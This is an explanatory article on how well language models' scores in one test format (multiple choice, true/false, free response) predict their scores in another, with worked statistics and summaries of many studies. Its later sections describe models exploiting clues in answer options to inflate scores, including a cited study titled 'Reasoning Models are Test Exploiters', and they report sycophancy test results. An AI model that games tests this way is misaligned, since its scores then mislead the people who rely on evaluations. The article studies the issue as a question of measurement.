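# Whether a language model's score in one test format predicts its score in another

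## What a test format is, and three ways one format can predict another

A language model is a program that writes text in response to text. Most of what people know about these models' abilities comes from benchmarks, which are collections of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the responses. Benchmarks differ in format. In some, the model picks from a list of answers (multiple choice), and in others it writes the answer itself (free response). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of these, 40.0% used multiple choice, 46.4% used free response, and 38.5% used free response of only a few words. Many used several formats.

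People often use a model's score in one test format to support a claim about its performance in another. For example, a hospital that reads about a model's result on a multiple-choice licensing exam wants to know how the model will answer patients, whose questions do not come with a list of possible answers. Whether the exam result is useful to the hospital depends on what the two formats have in common and what the hospital wants the score to predict.

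### One question in five formats

The capital of Australia is Canberra, and the usual wrong answer is Sydney. A tester can ask a model about this in at least five ways.

| Format | What the model receives | What it may return | How the tester scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The question, with Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth as options A to D | One letter | Correct if the letter is B |
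| True/false | "Sydney is the capital of Australia." | True or false | Correct if the response is "false" |
| Fill-in-the-blank | "The capital of Australia is ____." | A word or short phrase | Comparison with "Canberra" |
| Free response | "What is the capital of Australia?" | Any text | A person or a second model checks the text against "Canberra" |
| Later task | A request for a travel plan for a visit to Australia's parliament, many messages after the capital came up | A complete plan | Correct if the plan takes the traveller to Canberra |

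The five versions share one underlying question, called an *item*. Versions with the same content and correct answer are *paired items*. They allow the cleanest comparisons because any difference in results comes from the format or from chance. The free-response version tests *direct recall*, in which the model must state the fact when asked for it by name. The travel plan tests *delayed use*, in which the model must apply the fact even though the request doesn't mention a capital.

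The pairing is rarely perfect. A model can reject the statement about Sydney without knowing which city is right. Many questions also stop making sense when they are rewritten in another format. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started from 80,694 multiple-choice questions and wanted a multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open version of each. Screening for questions that would still make sense in every format left 30,669, and the final set held 11,842. A typical unsuitable question begins "which of the following" and has no single answer once the options are removed. Results from paired items therefore hold mainly for questions with one short, definite answer.

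The last three columns of the table are the three parts of a format: what the model receives, what response it may give, and how that response is scored. Educational testing has long treated these parts separately. 1EdTech's *QTI v3 Best Practices and Implementation Guide* (2024), which documents a technical standard for exchanging tests between software products, distinguishes presenting a question from collecting responses and from processing and scoring them. *Computer-Based Assessment in E-Learning* (Scalise and Gifford, 2006) focuses mostly on the response. It sorts 28 types of question into seven categories, from those where the test-taker only selects an answer, such as true/false, to those where the test-taker constructs the whole response, such as a project or a live demonstration.

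That ordering is an unreliable guide to difficulty for language models. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), a test on a method of organising software projects, reports about 94% accuracy on single-answer multiple choice but only 87.5% on true/false, even though random guessing gets half of true/false questions right. The paper's explanation is that a single restrictive word can make a true statement false. *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026), a benchmark of art-historical knowledge with seven formats, reports much larger gaps in the expected direction. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 94% on multiple choice and 23.9% on filling in blanks without a word list. But each format had its own questions, and only the multiple-choice set included questions from American exams, so the gap mixes the effect of the format with the difficulty of the questions.

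Scoring is the easiest part of a test format to overlook because it happens after the model has responded. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) compares two common ways to score a multiple-choice item. Under *cloze scoring*, the tester appends each candidate answer to the question separately, without showing the model the full list, and selects the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Under lettered scoring, the model receives the whole list, and its answer is the most probable letter. Switching between the two changes both what the model receives and the scoring rule, but within cloze scoring the rule can change alone. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its words or word pieces, and each piece lowers the sum, so the plain sum favours short answers. Taking the mean per piece removes that advantage. Another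 variant subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question. These rules can select different answers even when the model and the text it receives are the same.

### Selecting, verifying and generating an answer

Formats also differ in the kind of work they demand. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe the difference with sets. Let Q be a question, S the set of all texts of finite length, and A_Q the subset of S that contains the correct answers to Q. For the question about Australia, A_Q contains "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and every other way of putting it. The tasks are then:

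- **Generating:** given Q alone, return a response R that belongs to A_Q.
- **Verifying:** given Q and one response r, return 1 if r belongs to A_Q and 0 if it does not.
- **Selecting** (they call it discrimination): given Q, a correct answer a from A_Q, and wrong answers w_1 to w_n from outside A_Q, return a.

Free-response and fill-in-the-blank questions require the model to generate an answer, true/false questions require it to verify one, and multiple-choice questions require it to select one. The travel plan also requires generating an answer, which is harder here because nobody has stated Q.

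Chandak and colleagues compare how hard the tasks are by imagining a perfect solver for each and asking which solvers could also do the other tasks. A perfect verifier can select the correct answer from a list by checking each option and returning the one it accepts. A perfect selector cannot verify, because it is guaranteed to be right only when the list contains a correct answer, and a verifier may be given a single wrong one.

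How verifying relates to generating depends on how many correct answers exist. If there is exactly one, a perfect generator can verify a candidate by producing the correct answer and comparing the two. Using a verifier to generate would mean testing candidates one by one, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the text. With many correct answers, generating can become easier than verifying. If S is the set of texts up to some fixed length and A_Q is the set of correct answers, drawing texts at random from S and verifying each takes |S|/|A_Q| draws on average, which is few if correct answers are common. The paper's example is the task of writing down two networks of points and lines that differ in structure. Any two networks with different numbers of lines are a correct answer, but nobody knows a fast method for checking every possible pair. (The paper calls this checking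 problem NP-hard, but nobody has proved that.) Verifying can still be easy when there are many correct answers, as when the task is to name an odd number.

So difficulty does not carry over from one task to another by any general rule, and neither does success for real models, which are imperfect solvers. Suppose a model judges a single proposed answer correctly 90% of the time, independently for each answer. Chandak and colleagues give credit for verifying a four-option item only if the model accepts the right option and rejects the other three, so this model would earn credit on 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of items. It might do much better at selecting from the same list, where it only has to rank the right option above the rest.

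In their own tests, selecting was by far the easiest. On two benchmarks, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters appeared to score close to the maximum in multiple choice, while the largest models, at 32 billion, generated correct answers to only around 60% of the questions. Verification scores were close to generation scores. Individual questions can still be harder in multiple choice. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of audio comprehension, all five models answered one summarization question correctly in their own words, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer when given a list of options.

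The ability a benchmark is named for, such as "medical knowledge" or "reasoning", is not quite the same as selecting or generating an answer. Social scientists call an ability that nobody can measure directly a construct, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a test score supports claims about it. Bean and colleagues distinguish the phenomenon a benchmark's makers want to measure, the task, the metric that scores it, and the claim they draw from the result. Format belongs to the task and the metric. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two classic requirements from psychology to language models: tests of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish different constructs (discriminant validity). Format can interfere with both. If a multiple-choice history test agrees more closely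 with a multiple-choice chemistry test than with a free-response history test, some of that agreement probably comes from the shared format. Psychologists call this a *method effect*.

### Scores, rankings and items

"Multiple choice predicts free response" can mean that a model's score in one format gives its score in the other. A model that scores 70% in one would score 70% in the other, or a figure that can be computed from the 70%. It can also mean that both formats rank models in the same order, whatever their scores. The usual measure of this *rank agreement* is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Or it can mean that a model solves the same questions in both formats. *Item transfer* is the share of the items a model solved in one format that it also solved in the other.

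Which kind of prediction matters depends on the use. Someone choosing between two models needs to predict only which will score higher. Someone estimating how often a deployed system will be wrong needs to predict the score itself, and someone deciding whether to trust a model on particular facts needs to predict which items it will get right.

Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared chatbots on paired questions with and without answer options. Without options, accuracy fell by an average of 11.0 percentage points across regions for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 points for GPT-4o mini, so subtracting a fixed amount doesn't convert one score into the other. But the stronger model lost less than the weaker one, which widens the gap between them without changing their order. Chandak and colleagues, however, found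 that several models moved significantly up or down the rankings on two sets of difficult exam-style questions once they had to answer without options.

A model can also score about the same in two formats without consistently getting the same questions right. Chandak and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems. It answered about 52% correctly in free response and about 50% when asked to verify each option separately. But the results on individual questions agreed poorly, with a Scott's π of only 0.43, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

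### How guessing can preserve an order or reverse it

An invented example shows why models sometimes keep their ranking when the format changes and sometimes do not. A test has 100 questions with four options each. Model A can produce the right answer to 60 questions and model B to 55, and each picks the right option whenever it can produce the answer.

Suppose both models guess at random on the rest. On average, A gets a quarter of its remaining 40 questions right and scores 60 + 10 = 70. B gets a quarter of its remaining 45 right and scores 55 + 11.25, or about 66. Both scores overstate what the models can produce, but the order is right on average. Luck would put B ahead in roughly one run out of seven.

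Now suppose that B can exclude two wrong options on each question it cannot answer, while A still guesses blindly. B then guesses between two options, gets half of those 45 questions right, and scores 55 + 22.5 = 77.5. B now outscores A, although neither model can produce more answers than before. If B could exclude only one wrong option, it would score 55 + 45/3 = 70 and tie with A.

The standard correction for guessing does not fix this. It subtracts 25 from the score and divides by 75, so that blind guessing earns zero. Model A's 70 becomes 60%, which is exactly the share of answers A can produce. Model B's 77.5 becomes 70%, which is fifteen points too high, because the correction assumes that B guessed blindly when it had first excluded some wrong options. Exclusion is an *option shortcut*, a way to select the right option from information in the options without being able to produce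 the answer. How much such shortcuts add to a score varies with the model and the test.

Some gaps between formats remain after scores are corrected for chance. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on 670 problems from atmospheric science, first as multiple-choice questions with four options and then as calculations to be done with code. Computed answers counted as correct if they fell within 20% of the reference. The multiple-choice scores, corrected for chance, were still 12 to 39 points higher. The models may have scored higher by eliminating options or working backwards from them. But the code format also required them to write a working program, and faulty answer keys in the source benchmark account for part of the range.

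### Why item transfer needs a base rate

Suppose next that a model takes the same 100 items in two formats, scores 70% in each, and solves 50 of the items in both. The scores agree exactly, and item transfer is 50/70, or 71%. But the model solves 70% of all items in the second format, so it would solve about 70% of the items it solved in the first even if success in the two formats were unrelated. Item transfer is only about one percentage point above that baseline. Two scores of 70% also require an overlap of at least 40 items, so item transfer could not have been lower than 57%.

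Item transfer should be compared with the base rate, which is the share of all items that the model solves in the format being predicted. A lower item transfer can mean a closer connection between formats if the base rate is also lower. For example, if a model scored 20% in each format and item transfer were 50%, an item solved in one format would be two and a half times as likely as the average item to be solved in the other.

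*LongAudioSpan* shows why item transfer needs to be compared with the base rate. It graded open answers against a rubric and set aside the partly correct ones, about 39% of all pairings of a model with a question. Of all pairings, 21% were correct in both formats, 15% in neither, 19% only in multiple choice and 6% only in the open answer. Item transfer is therefore 21/40, or 53%, from multiple choice to open answers, and 21/27, or 78%, in the other direction. The second figure is higher only because multiple choice was the easier format, not because open answers are the better predictor. Among the remaining pairings, the base rates are 44% for open answers and 66% for multiple choice, and each transfer figure is about 1.2 times the base rate of the format being predicted. This ratio is always the same in both directions. Even 1.2 may overstate how closely the formats agree on individual items,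 because the figures pool five models, and a model that is good in both formats adds to the overlap on its own.

The same check works for more than two formats. Liu and colleagues counted an item as solved in a format if the model answered at least two of three rewordings correctly. GLM4-9B, a small open model, solved 47.7% of items in multiple choice, 62.6% in true/false, 24.8% in fill-in-the-blank and 26.6% as open questions. It solved 12.1% in all four. If successes in the four formats were unrelated, that figure would be about 2.0%, the product of the four accuracies. The highest it could be is 24.8%, the accuracy in the hardest format. The model therefore solved the same items across formats far more often than chance would predict. Still, of the items it solved as fill-in-the-blank questions, it failed about half in at least one other format. Some of those failures are due to ordinary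 unreliability, which would also appear if one repeated a single format.

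## Experiments that ask the same questions with and without answer options

Giving a model the same questions with and without answer options is the most direct way to measure how the options affect its score. Researchers have done this with mathematics problems, science exams, news, medical cases and tests of social bias. Scores usually fall when the options are removed, but the size of the drop varies widely, and on some tests scores rise.

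Without the options, some questions no longer have a single correct answer, and someone has to decide whether each free response is correct. Keeping those questions or misgrading responses can produce a score gap between the formats that has nothing to do with the model's ability.

### Choosing the questions and grading the answers

*Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen, 2024), an early large-scale attempt, used GPT-4 to sort 41,955 multiple-choice questions from nine benchmarks. GPT-4 first judged whether each question could be asked without its options, then rated the rejected questions from 1 to 10 so that the higher-rated ones could be restored. This left 23,839 questions. A manual check of samples from the first step found that about 40% of the rejected questions were suitable and about 5% of the accepted ones were not.

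The final set still included 3,915 questions from HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. A model can write many sensible continuations that don't match the reference answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports an average fall in score of about 25 percentage points in that experiment, and questions like these probably account for some of the fall.

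Chandak and colleagues relied more on human checks. They used two exam benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (12,000 questions from many subjects, with up to ten options each) and GPQA Diamond (198 very difficult science questions). For MMLU-Pro, they had a model rate whether each question made sense without its options, kept about 5,500 questions, and drew a sample of 800 balanced across subjects. Four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B) each answered 200 of these. All four answered every GPQA Diamond question.

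Two of the researchers then graded the responses independently, using web search and calculators. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated whether the response matched the reference answer, whether the question was specific enough to answer without options, and whether it had only one correct answer. A numerical response had to come within 1% of the reference. The main results cover only the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that both graders found specific and unambiguous. This removed many questions on law, psychology and history. Because the graders compared each response with the answer key, any errors in the key remain in the results.

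The human grades were also used to test automated grading. In *answer matching*, a second model receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and decides whether the response matches. Recent models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other, and even a model with only 4 billion parameters came close. Models that judged responses without a reference answer did worse. For two of the strongest, DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini, more than 80% of the errors were wrong responses accepted as correct. Grading free responses with such a judge will therefore tend to understate the gap between formats.

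### Measuring agreement with Scott's π

The share of responses on which two gradings agree can be misleading. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a useless grader that marks everything as correct will still agree with the true grades 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore use Scott's π, which compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement that chance would produce, P_e:

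π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

If one grading marks a share p of the responses as correct and the other marks a share q, then

P_e = ((p + q)/2)² + (1 − (p + q)/2)²

For the useless grader, p is 0.7 and q is 1, so P_e is 0.745. Observed agreement is only 0.7, so π is −0.18.

The same formula can measure how well two formats agree on which questions a model gets right. Here P_o is the share of questions with the same result in both formats, and p and q are the model's scores in the two formats. The paper uses π instead of the better-known Cohen's κ because, for a given observed agreement, κ rises as the two scores move further apart. A large difference between the scores lowers π.

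### Agreement on hard mathematics problems

A program can grade free responses to math problems by rule, without human graders. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the hardest problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They compared the results with those from several other ways of testing it.

| Method | What the tested model does | Scott's π with the rule-based grade |
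|---|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | Assigns a probability to each candidate answer, without seeing a list | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | Selects from the full list | 0.26 |
| Verification | Accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| Model judge without a reference answer (DeepSeek V3) | Writes a free response | 0.72 |
| Answer matching (Qwen3-1.7B) | Writes a free response | 0.97 |
| Answer matching (DeepSeek V3) | Writes a free response | 0.98 |

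The top and bottom halves of the table aren't directly comparable. Answer matching and the model judge grade the same free response that the program graded, so they can agree with it almost perfectly. The other three methods give the model a new task. A fairer ceiling for them would be the agreement between two separate free-response attempts, which would also be below 1 because models don't solve exactly the same problems every time.

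Cloze scoring also doesn't let the model work through a problem before the tester reads off the probabilities, and hard mathematics requires that work. The paper offers this as a possible reason for cloze scoring's poor result.

The paper gives enough information to estimate how the multiple-choice and free-response results overlap. The model scored about 52% in free response, π was 0.26, and about 85% of the disagreements were problems that it solved only in multiple choice. Those three figures imply roughly the following results per 100 problems:

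| | Correct in free response | Wrong in free response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in multiple choice | 47 | 29 | 76 |
| Wrong in multiple choice | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Of the 76 problems the model solved in multiple choice, it solved 47 (62%) in free response, only ten points above its free-response score of 52% on all the problems. Of the 24 it got wrong in multiple choice, it solved only 5 (21%) in free response. So on this test, a wrong choice was fairly good evidence that the model could not produce the answer, while a right choice was weak evidence that it could.

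The π between multiple choice and free response was only 0.26, but with scores of 76% and 52%, it could not have exceeded about 0.48, even if the model had chosen correctly on every problem it could solve without options. Verification had almost the same score as free response, so its π could have reached about 0.96, but it was only 0.43. Much of the difference between 0.26 and 0.43 therefore comes from multiple choice being easier rather than from a weaker connection between the individual results.

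The model solved 29 of the 48 problems it had failed in free response when it was given four options, while blind guessing would have gotten about 12. It might have solved some of the 29 on another free-response attempt. But the options can also alert a model to a mistake when its answer is not listed, a sign it does not get in free response. On the exam benchmarks, Chandak and colleagues observed that models usually worked out an answer first and, if it was not on the list, tried again or checked the options one by one.

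### When rankings survive

Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models on 126 GPQA Diamond questions with and without answer options. Removing the options lowered scores by more than 20 points across the models. The best model scored about 60%.

The ranking also changed. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. The paper suggests that companies tune these commercial models for conversation, which is more like free response than an exam. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared finished models and could not isolate the effect of tuning.

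The grader does not seem to explain the changes, because rankings stayed nearly the same with three different answer-matching models. The choice of questions did affect the results. When the researchers put the unsuitable questions back into MMLU-Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also dropped considerably, which they had not done on the filtered set.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* found that chatbots scored much lower without answer options, but their ranking did not change. The questions were about details in the day's BBC reports, and the multiple-choice version of each had five options. The chatbots could search the web. The comparison used questions from one day in April 2026. Five chatbots each answered 150 questions in both formats and Gemini 3 Pro answered 100, for a total of 850 pairs of answers. Three model judges graded the free responses against reference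 answers, and all three agreed on 805 of the 850.

Overall accuracy was 86.9% in multiple choice and between 70.2% and 71.1% in free response, depending on the judge. All three judges ranked the six chatbots in the same order as multiple choice did. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 720.

Whether two models swap ranks depends on the gap between their scores and how differently the change of format affects them. A model that leads by ten points in multiple choice falls behind only if removing the options lowers its score by over ten points more than the other model's. The news chatbots' losses differed by enough to reorder models with close scores, but the weaker chatbots generally lost more, so the change of format mostly widened the gaps between models.

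The news chatbots' scores were also further apart to begin with. In the main two-week study, which used only multiple choice, they ranged from 69.0% to 95.6%. GPT-4o mini trailed the next chatbot by 16 points, so there was little doubt that it ranked last. But the top two were only 0.6 points apart, which is less than one question on a 150-question test. If models that close keep their order in another format, it is partly by luck.

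Seventeen models form 136 pairs, whereas six form only 15, so a longer ranking has many more opportunities for a swap. Some swaps can arise by chance, because a score near 50% on 126 questions has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and two models with similar abilities could easily trade places on a second test in the same format. But Chandak and colleagues found that several changes in rank were statistically significant. The unchanged order of the news chatbots is good evidence that multiple choice can separate strong systems from weak ones, but much weaker evidence that it can identify the better of two similar systems.

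### The case for multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests are quick to run and unambiguous to mark. If they also predict free-response scores well enough, the time saved may justify some loss of accuracy. *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) made this case by converting free-response benchmarks into multiple choice, starting with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

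The researchers were concerned that free-response scores have errors of their own. The usual scoring program looks for a final answer in an expected place and finds none if the model repeats itself, writes a computer program or presents the answer differently. Such a response counts as wrong even when the mathematics is right. Multiple choice avoids this because the tester can take the option letter to which the model gives the highest probability. It is also much faster. On the same machine, one model with 32 billion parameters needed seven hours for the original test and 13 minutes for the multiple-choice version.

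How well multiple-choice scores predict free-response scores depends on where the wrong options come from. Zhang and colleagues took the wrong options from mistakes that models had actually made on each problem. Across ten versions of the test, the average correlation between multiple-choice and free-response scores was 0.859. When they instead used random numbers near the correct answer, the correlation fell to 0.705, which reduced the shared variance from about 74% to about 50%.

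These correlations come from GSM8K alone. The researchers also converted MATH to multiple choice but did not compare those scores with free-response scores. They expected most of their conclusions to carry over because MATH has more questions. More questions would make the scores more precise, but would not ensure that the two formats measure the same thing.

Chandak and colleagues used the multiple-choice version of MATH from this project and found an agreement of only 0.26 on individual problems. The two results are compatible because a correlation across models uses only each model's total score, which can be predictable even when its results on individual problems are not.

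To see how, imagine that every model behaves roughly as Qwen2.5-7B did. In multiple choice, each one gets 90% of the problems it can solve in free response and 60% of those it can't. If F is a model's free-response score in per cent, its multiple-choice score will be

0.9F + 0.6(100 − F) = 60 + 0.3F

A model that scores 30% in free response would score 69% in multiple choice, and one that scores 50% would score 75%. Scores in the two formats would correlate perfectly across models, so the ranking would be the same in both. But a correct choice on a given problem would still be weak evidence that the model could solve it without options.

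The formula also shows why models with similar scores can change order between formats. A ten-point lead in free response shrinks to three points in multiple choice. A rival that scores 50% in free response can overtake the leader by correctly answering 70%, instead of 60%, of the problems it can't solve in free response, which adds five points to its multiple-choice score.

Developers want to test a model repeatedly during training, but generating long responses each time takes a lot of compute. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) recast four free-response benchmarks as selection tasks that need less compute. They tested eight small open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on these tasks at various stages of training. The researchers call the tasks multiple choice, but they use length-adjusted cloze scoring, so the models never see a list of options.

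They took random wrong answers from other questions in the same benchmark. They generated plausible ones with a language model or, for programming, by slightly altering code. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation with free response.

| Benchmark | Ability | Random wrong answers | Plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA | Factual knowledge | 1.00 | 0.90 |
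| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading | 0.80 | Not used |
| HumanEvalPack | Programming | 0.67 | 0.70 |

These correlations look strong, but they seem to be based on fewer than eight models. The paper gives a p-value of 0.04 for a correlation of 0.90 and 0.10 for 0.80, which fits a ranking of five models. With eight, a correlation of 0.90 would have a p-value of about 0.002, and a correlation that rounds to 0.80 would be impossible without ties. In a ranking of five, 0.90 means that one pair of neighbours has swapped places and 0.80 means that two pairs have, so one more swap would change the result noticeably.

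It is also unclear how much of the agreement comes from asking the same questions. Hangya and colleagues checked this by replacing the recast TriviaQA with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with entirely different questions. Rank agreement with free-response TriviaQA was still 0.90, which suggests that the selection tasks mainly measure which models are better overall. But another substitute, a set of yes-or-no reading questions called BoolQ, had a rank agreement of −0.30 with SQuAD 2.0. With so few models, that figure is compatible with no relationship.

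The comparison within each model is closer to the intended use. As training progressed, scores on the selection tasks and the free-response versions rose together, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.87. Almost any two measures of ability will rise together while a model is learning, so correlations of this size are not very hard to reach. They are still useful to a developer who only wants to know whether training is going well. Converting the programming benchmark to a selection task cut the time for one test from nearly two hours to under a minute, while converting GSM8K cut its time only by about half. The paper recommends still running the free-response tests occasionally.

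Cloze scoring ranked a few small models in much the same order as free response did, but the two formats barely agreed on which hard mathematics problems Qwen2.5-7B could solve. The models and questions differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. The findings support using a selection task, which takes little compute, to track a model's general progress, but a developer who needs to know what the model can do on particular problems will still have to let it answer them.

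### Cases where the gap varies or reverses

Free response was harder in the experiments described so far, and unpaired results from the art-history benchmark EduArt also suggest that it is harder. Some other paired experiments suggest the opposite.

In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven AI systems on difficult cases from medical practice, most of them involving X-rays or other images. Six cases appeared in both multiple-choice and free-response formats, which gives 42 pairs of verdicts. The two verdicts differed in 16 pairs. In ten of these, the system's answer passed only in free response, and in the other six it passed only in multiple choice.

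| Case | Passed in multiple choice (of 7) | Passed in free response (of 7) | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerative condition of the neck | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Pelvic injury | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Failed knee fixation | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Hip fracture with another illness | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Several leg injuries | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Deformity on both sides in a child | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The apparent advantage of free response comes from a single case, the neck case. Without it, four verdicts changed in favour of free response and six in favour of multiple choice. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 53% for the share of verdicts that change, but this treats the 42 pairs as independent. The real uncertainty is larger because, as the paper documents, systems that look at the same image often make the same mistake.

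Verdicts agreed on 26 of the 42 pairs (62%). Since most answers failed, chance alone would produce about 64% agreement, and Scott's π is roughly −0.05. Of the eight pairs that passed in multiple choice, two (25%) also passed in free response, slightly below the overall free-response pass rate of 29%. In this small sample, passing in one format did not make a system more likely to pass in the other.

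Several things besides the options could have caused this. Each system answered each version once, and the graders noticed that some systems gave different answers to the same case on different days. Ordinary variation between runs must therefore account for some of the changes. The pass criteria also differed. In multiple choice, a system had to select the right option and interpret the evidence correctly. In free response, the graders asked whether the answer would be acceptable care, and their notes mention that a system could pass by describing every reasonable treatment without committing to one. (The researchers may also offer evaluations on their unpublished cases as a service.)

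Gringras found a more consistent advantage for free response, on tests of behaviour rather than capability. One of these tests, BBQ, measures social bias. Each question describes a situation involving people from different social groups and asks, for example, which of them did something wrong. When the passage doesn't contain the answer, as in some versions, the correct response is that there isn't enough information, but a biased model answers according to a stereotype.

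Five models answered 60 BBQ questions in both formats, along with matched questions from four other tests. Each model answered once directly and once through a procedure that combined several responses, and the table averages over both.

| Test | What it measures | Multiple choice | Free response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
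| Sycophancy test | Not simply agreeing with the user | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| AI factual recall | Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

All five models did better on BBQ without options, by between 3.3 and 9.2 points. Vague answers to the questions with insufficient information don't explain this, because accuracy rose even more, from 91.1% to 99.3%, on the 28 questions where the passage did contain the answer. On MMLU, which tests capability, all five models did worse without options, by 7 to 11 points. A few questions referred to the missing options, and removing those questions reduced the gap from 8.8 points to 6.0 when the models answered directly.

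A likely reason for the opposite directions is that the options give the model an answer it might not have produced on its own, which is the correct one on a knowledge test and the stereotyped one on a bias test. Gringras proposes a similar explanation for sycophancy but does not test it.

Scoring could also explain part of the difference. A program extracted the chosen option from multiple-choice responses, while a model judge graded free responses using a separate rubric for each test. A lenient rubric would raise free-response scores. An AI-assisted check of 30 free responses to BBQ found no wrongly accepted answers, which makes a large scoring error on that test less likely. The sample is too small to rule out a modest error, which could matter because BBQ's gap was only 4.8 points.

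The format also affected comparisons between models. In multiple choice, GPT-5.2 had the lowest BBQ score, at 90.0%, more than six points below the best. In free response, all five models scored between 97.5% and 100%, which left little difference between them. Sycophancy scores still differed widely in free response, but the models' order changed. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 32.9 points without options and GPT-5.2 gained only 2.9, which moved Opus from second place to first.

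## How models use the answer options

Answer options can help a model in two ways. The right option may stand out from the wrong ones even without the question. Or the options may help only in combination with the question, as when a model substitutes each proposed number into an equation to see which fits. Researchers have separated these two kinds of help by hiding the question and by changing when the model first sees the options.

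### Hiding the question

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models on three benchmarks, showing them the answer options without the questions, along with 5 to 25 solved examples in the same form. If the options contain no clues, a model can do no better than always choosing the letter that is most often correct. The models beat that baseline significantly in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 33 percentage points. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 70B chose the right ending 58.5% of the time. HellaSwag was also the only one of the three benchmarks where people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

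Memorization of the benchmarks does not seem to explain the result. The researchers also showed the models the questions with four blank options, or with the right answer printed beside all four letters. A model could do well on these versions only by remembering the correct letter. Accuracy rose above the baseline only once, by a small margin.

Chandak and colleagues went further and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They then tested it on new sets of options from the same benchmark. The last column below shows the results after the standard correction for guessing.

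| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |

Some of the clues are crude. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen expands. Nine of its ten options are in joules per kelvin, and the correct one is "0" with no unit. In a biology question, the correct option is far longer than the other nine. A different classifier might find clues that this one missed, so the table gives a minimum for how well a model can tell right options from wrong ones.

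Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro from the answer options alone after it was trained on labelled examples to recognise patterns in each benchmark. Without that training, it scored 23%. The higher score does not show that a model uses these clues when it can also see the question, since it may not have learned the patterns and may be able to answer without them.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with 820 questions on which the options alone cannot help. They searched six commonsense benchmarks for pairs of questions in which the right answer to each appeared among the wrong options of the other. They then gave both questions in each pair the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain". Each option was right for only one of the two questions, so a model that ignored the questions would get half of them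 right.

Twelve models ranked almost the same on these questions as on the original benchmarks. Kendall's τ, which is the number of model pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by all pairs, was 0.88 in one set-up and 0.91 in another. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so about four pairs changed order in the first set-up and three in the second. No model therefore owed its high rank mainly to option shortcuts. But a shortcut that raised every model's score by a similar amount would leave the ranking unchanged, so the ranking is little guide to how inflated the scores were. The models were also older ones that answered without reasoning first. The result doesn't conflict with the ranking changes that Chandak and colleagues found, because those appeared when they removed the options.

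### Showing the options before or after the reasoning

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to use the options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models, 11 of them reasoning models, on 15 benchmarks, and varied what each model saw before it began to reason.

| Configuration | First step | Second step |
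|---|---|---|
| Free response | Sees the question, reasons and writes an answer | None |
| Options first | Sees the question and options, reasons and chooses | None |
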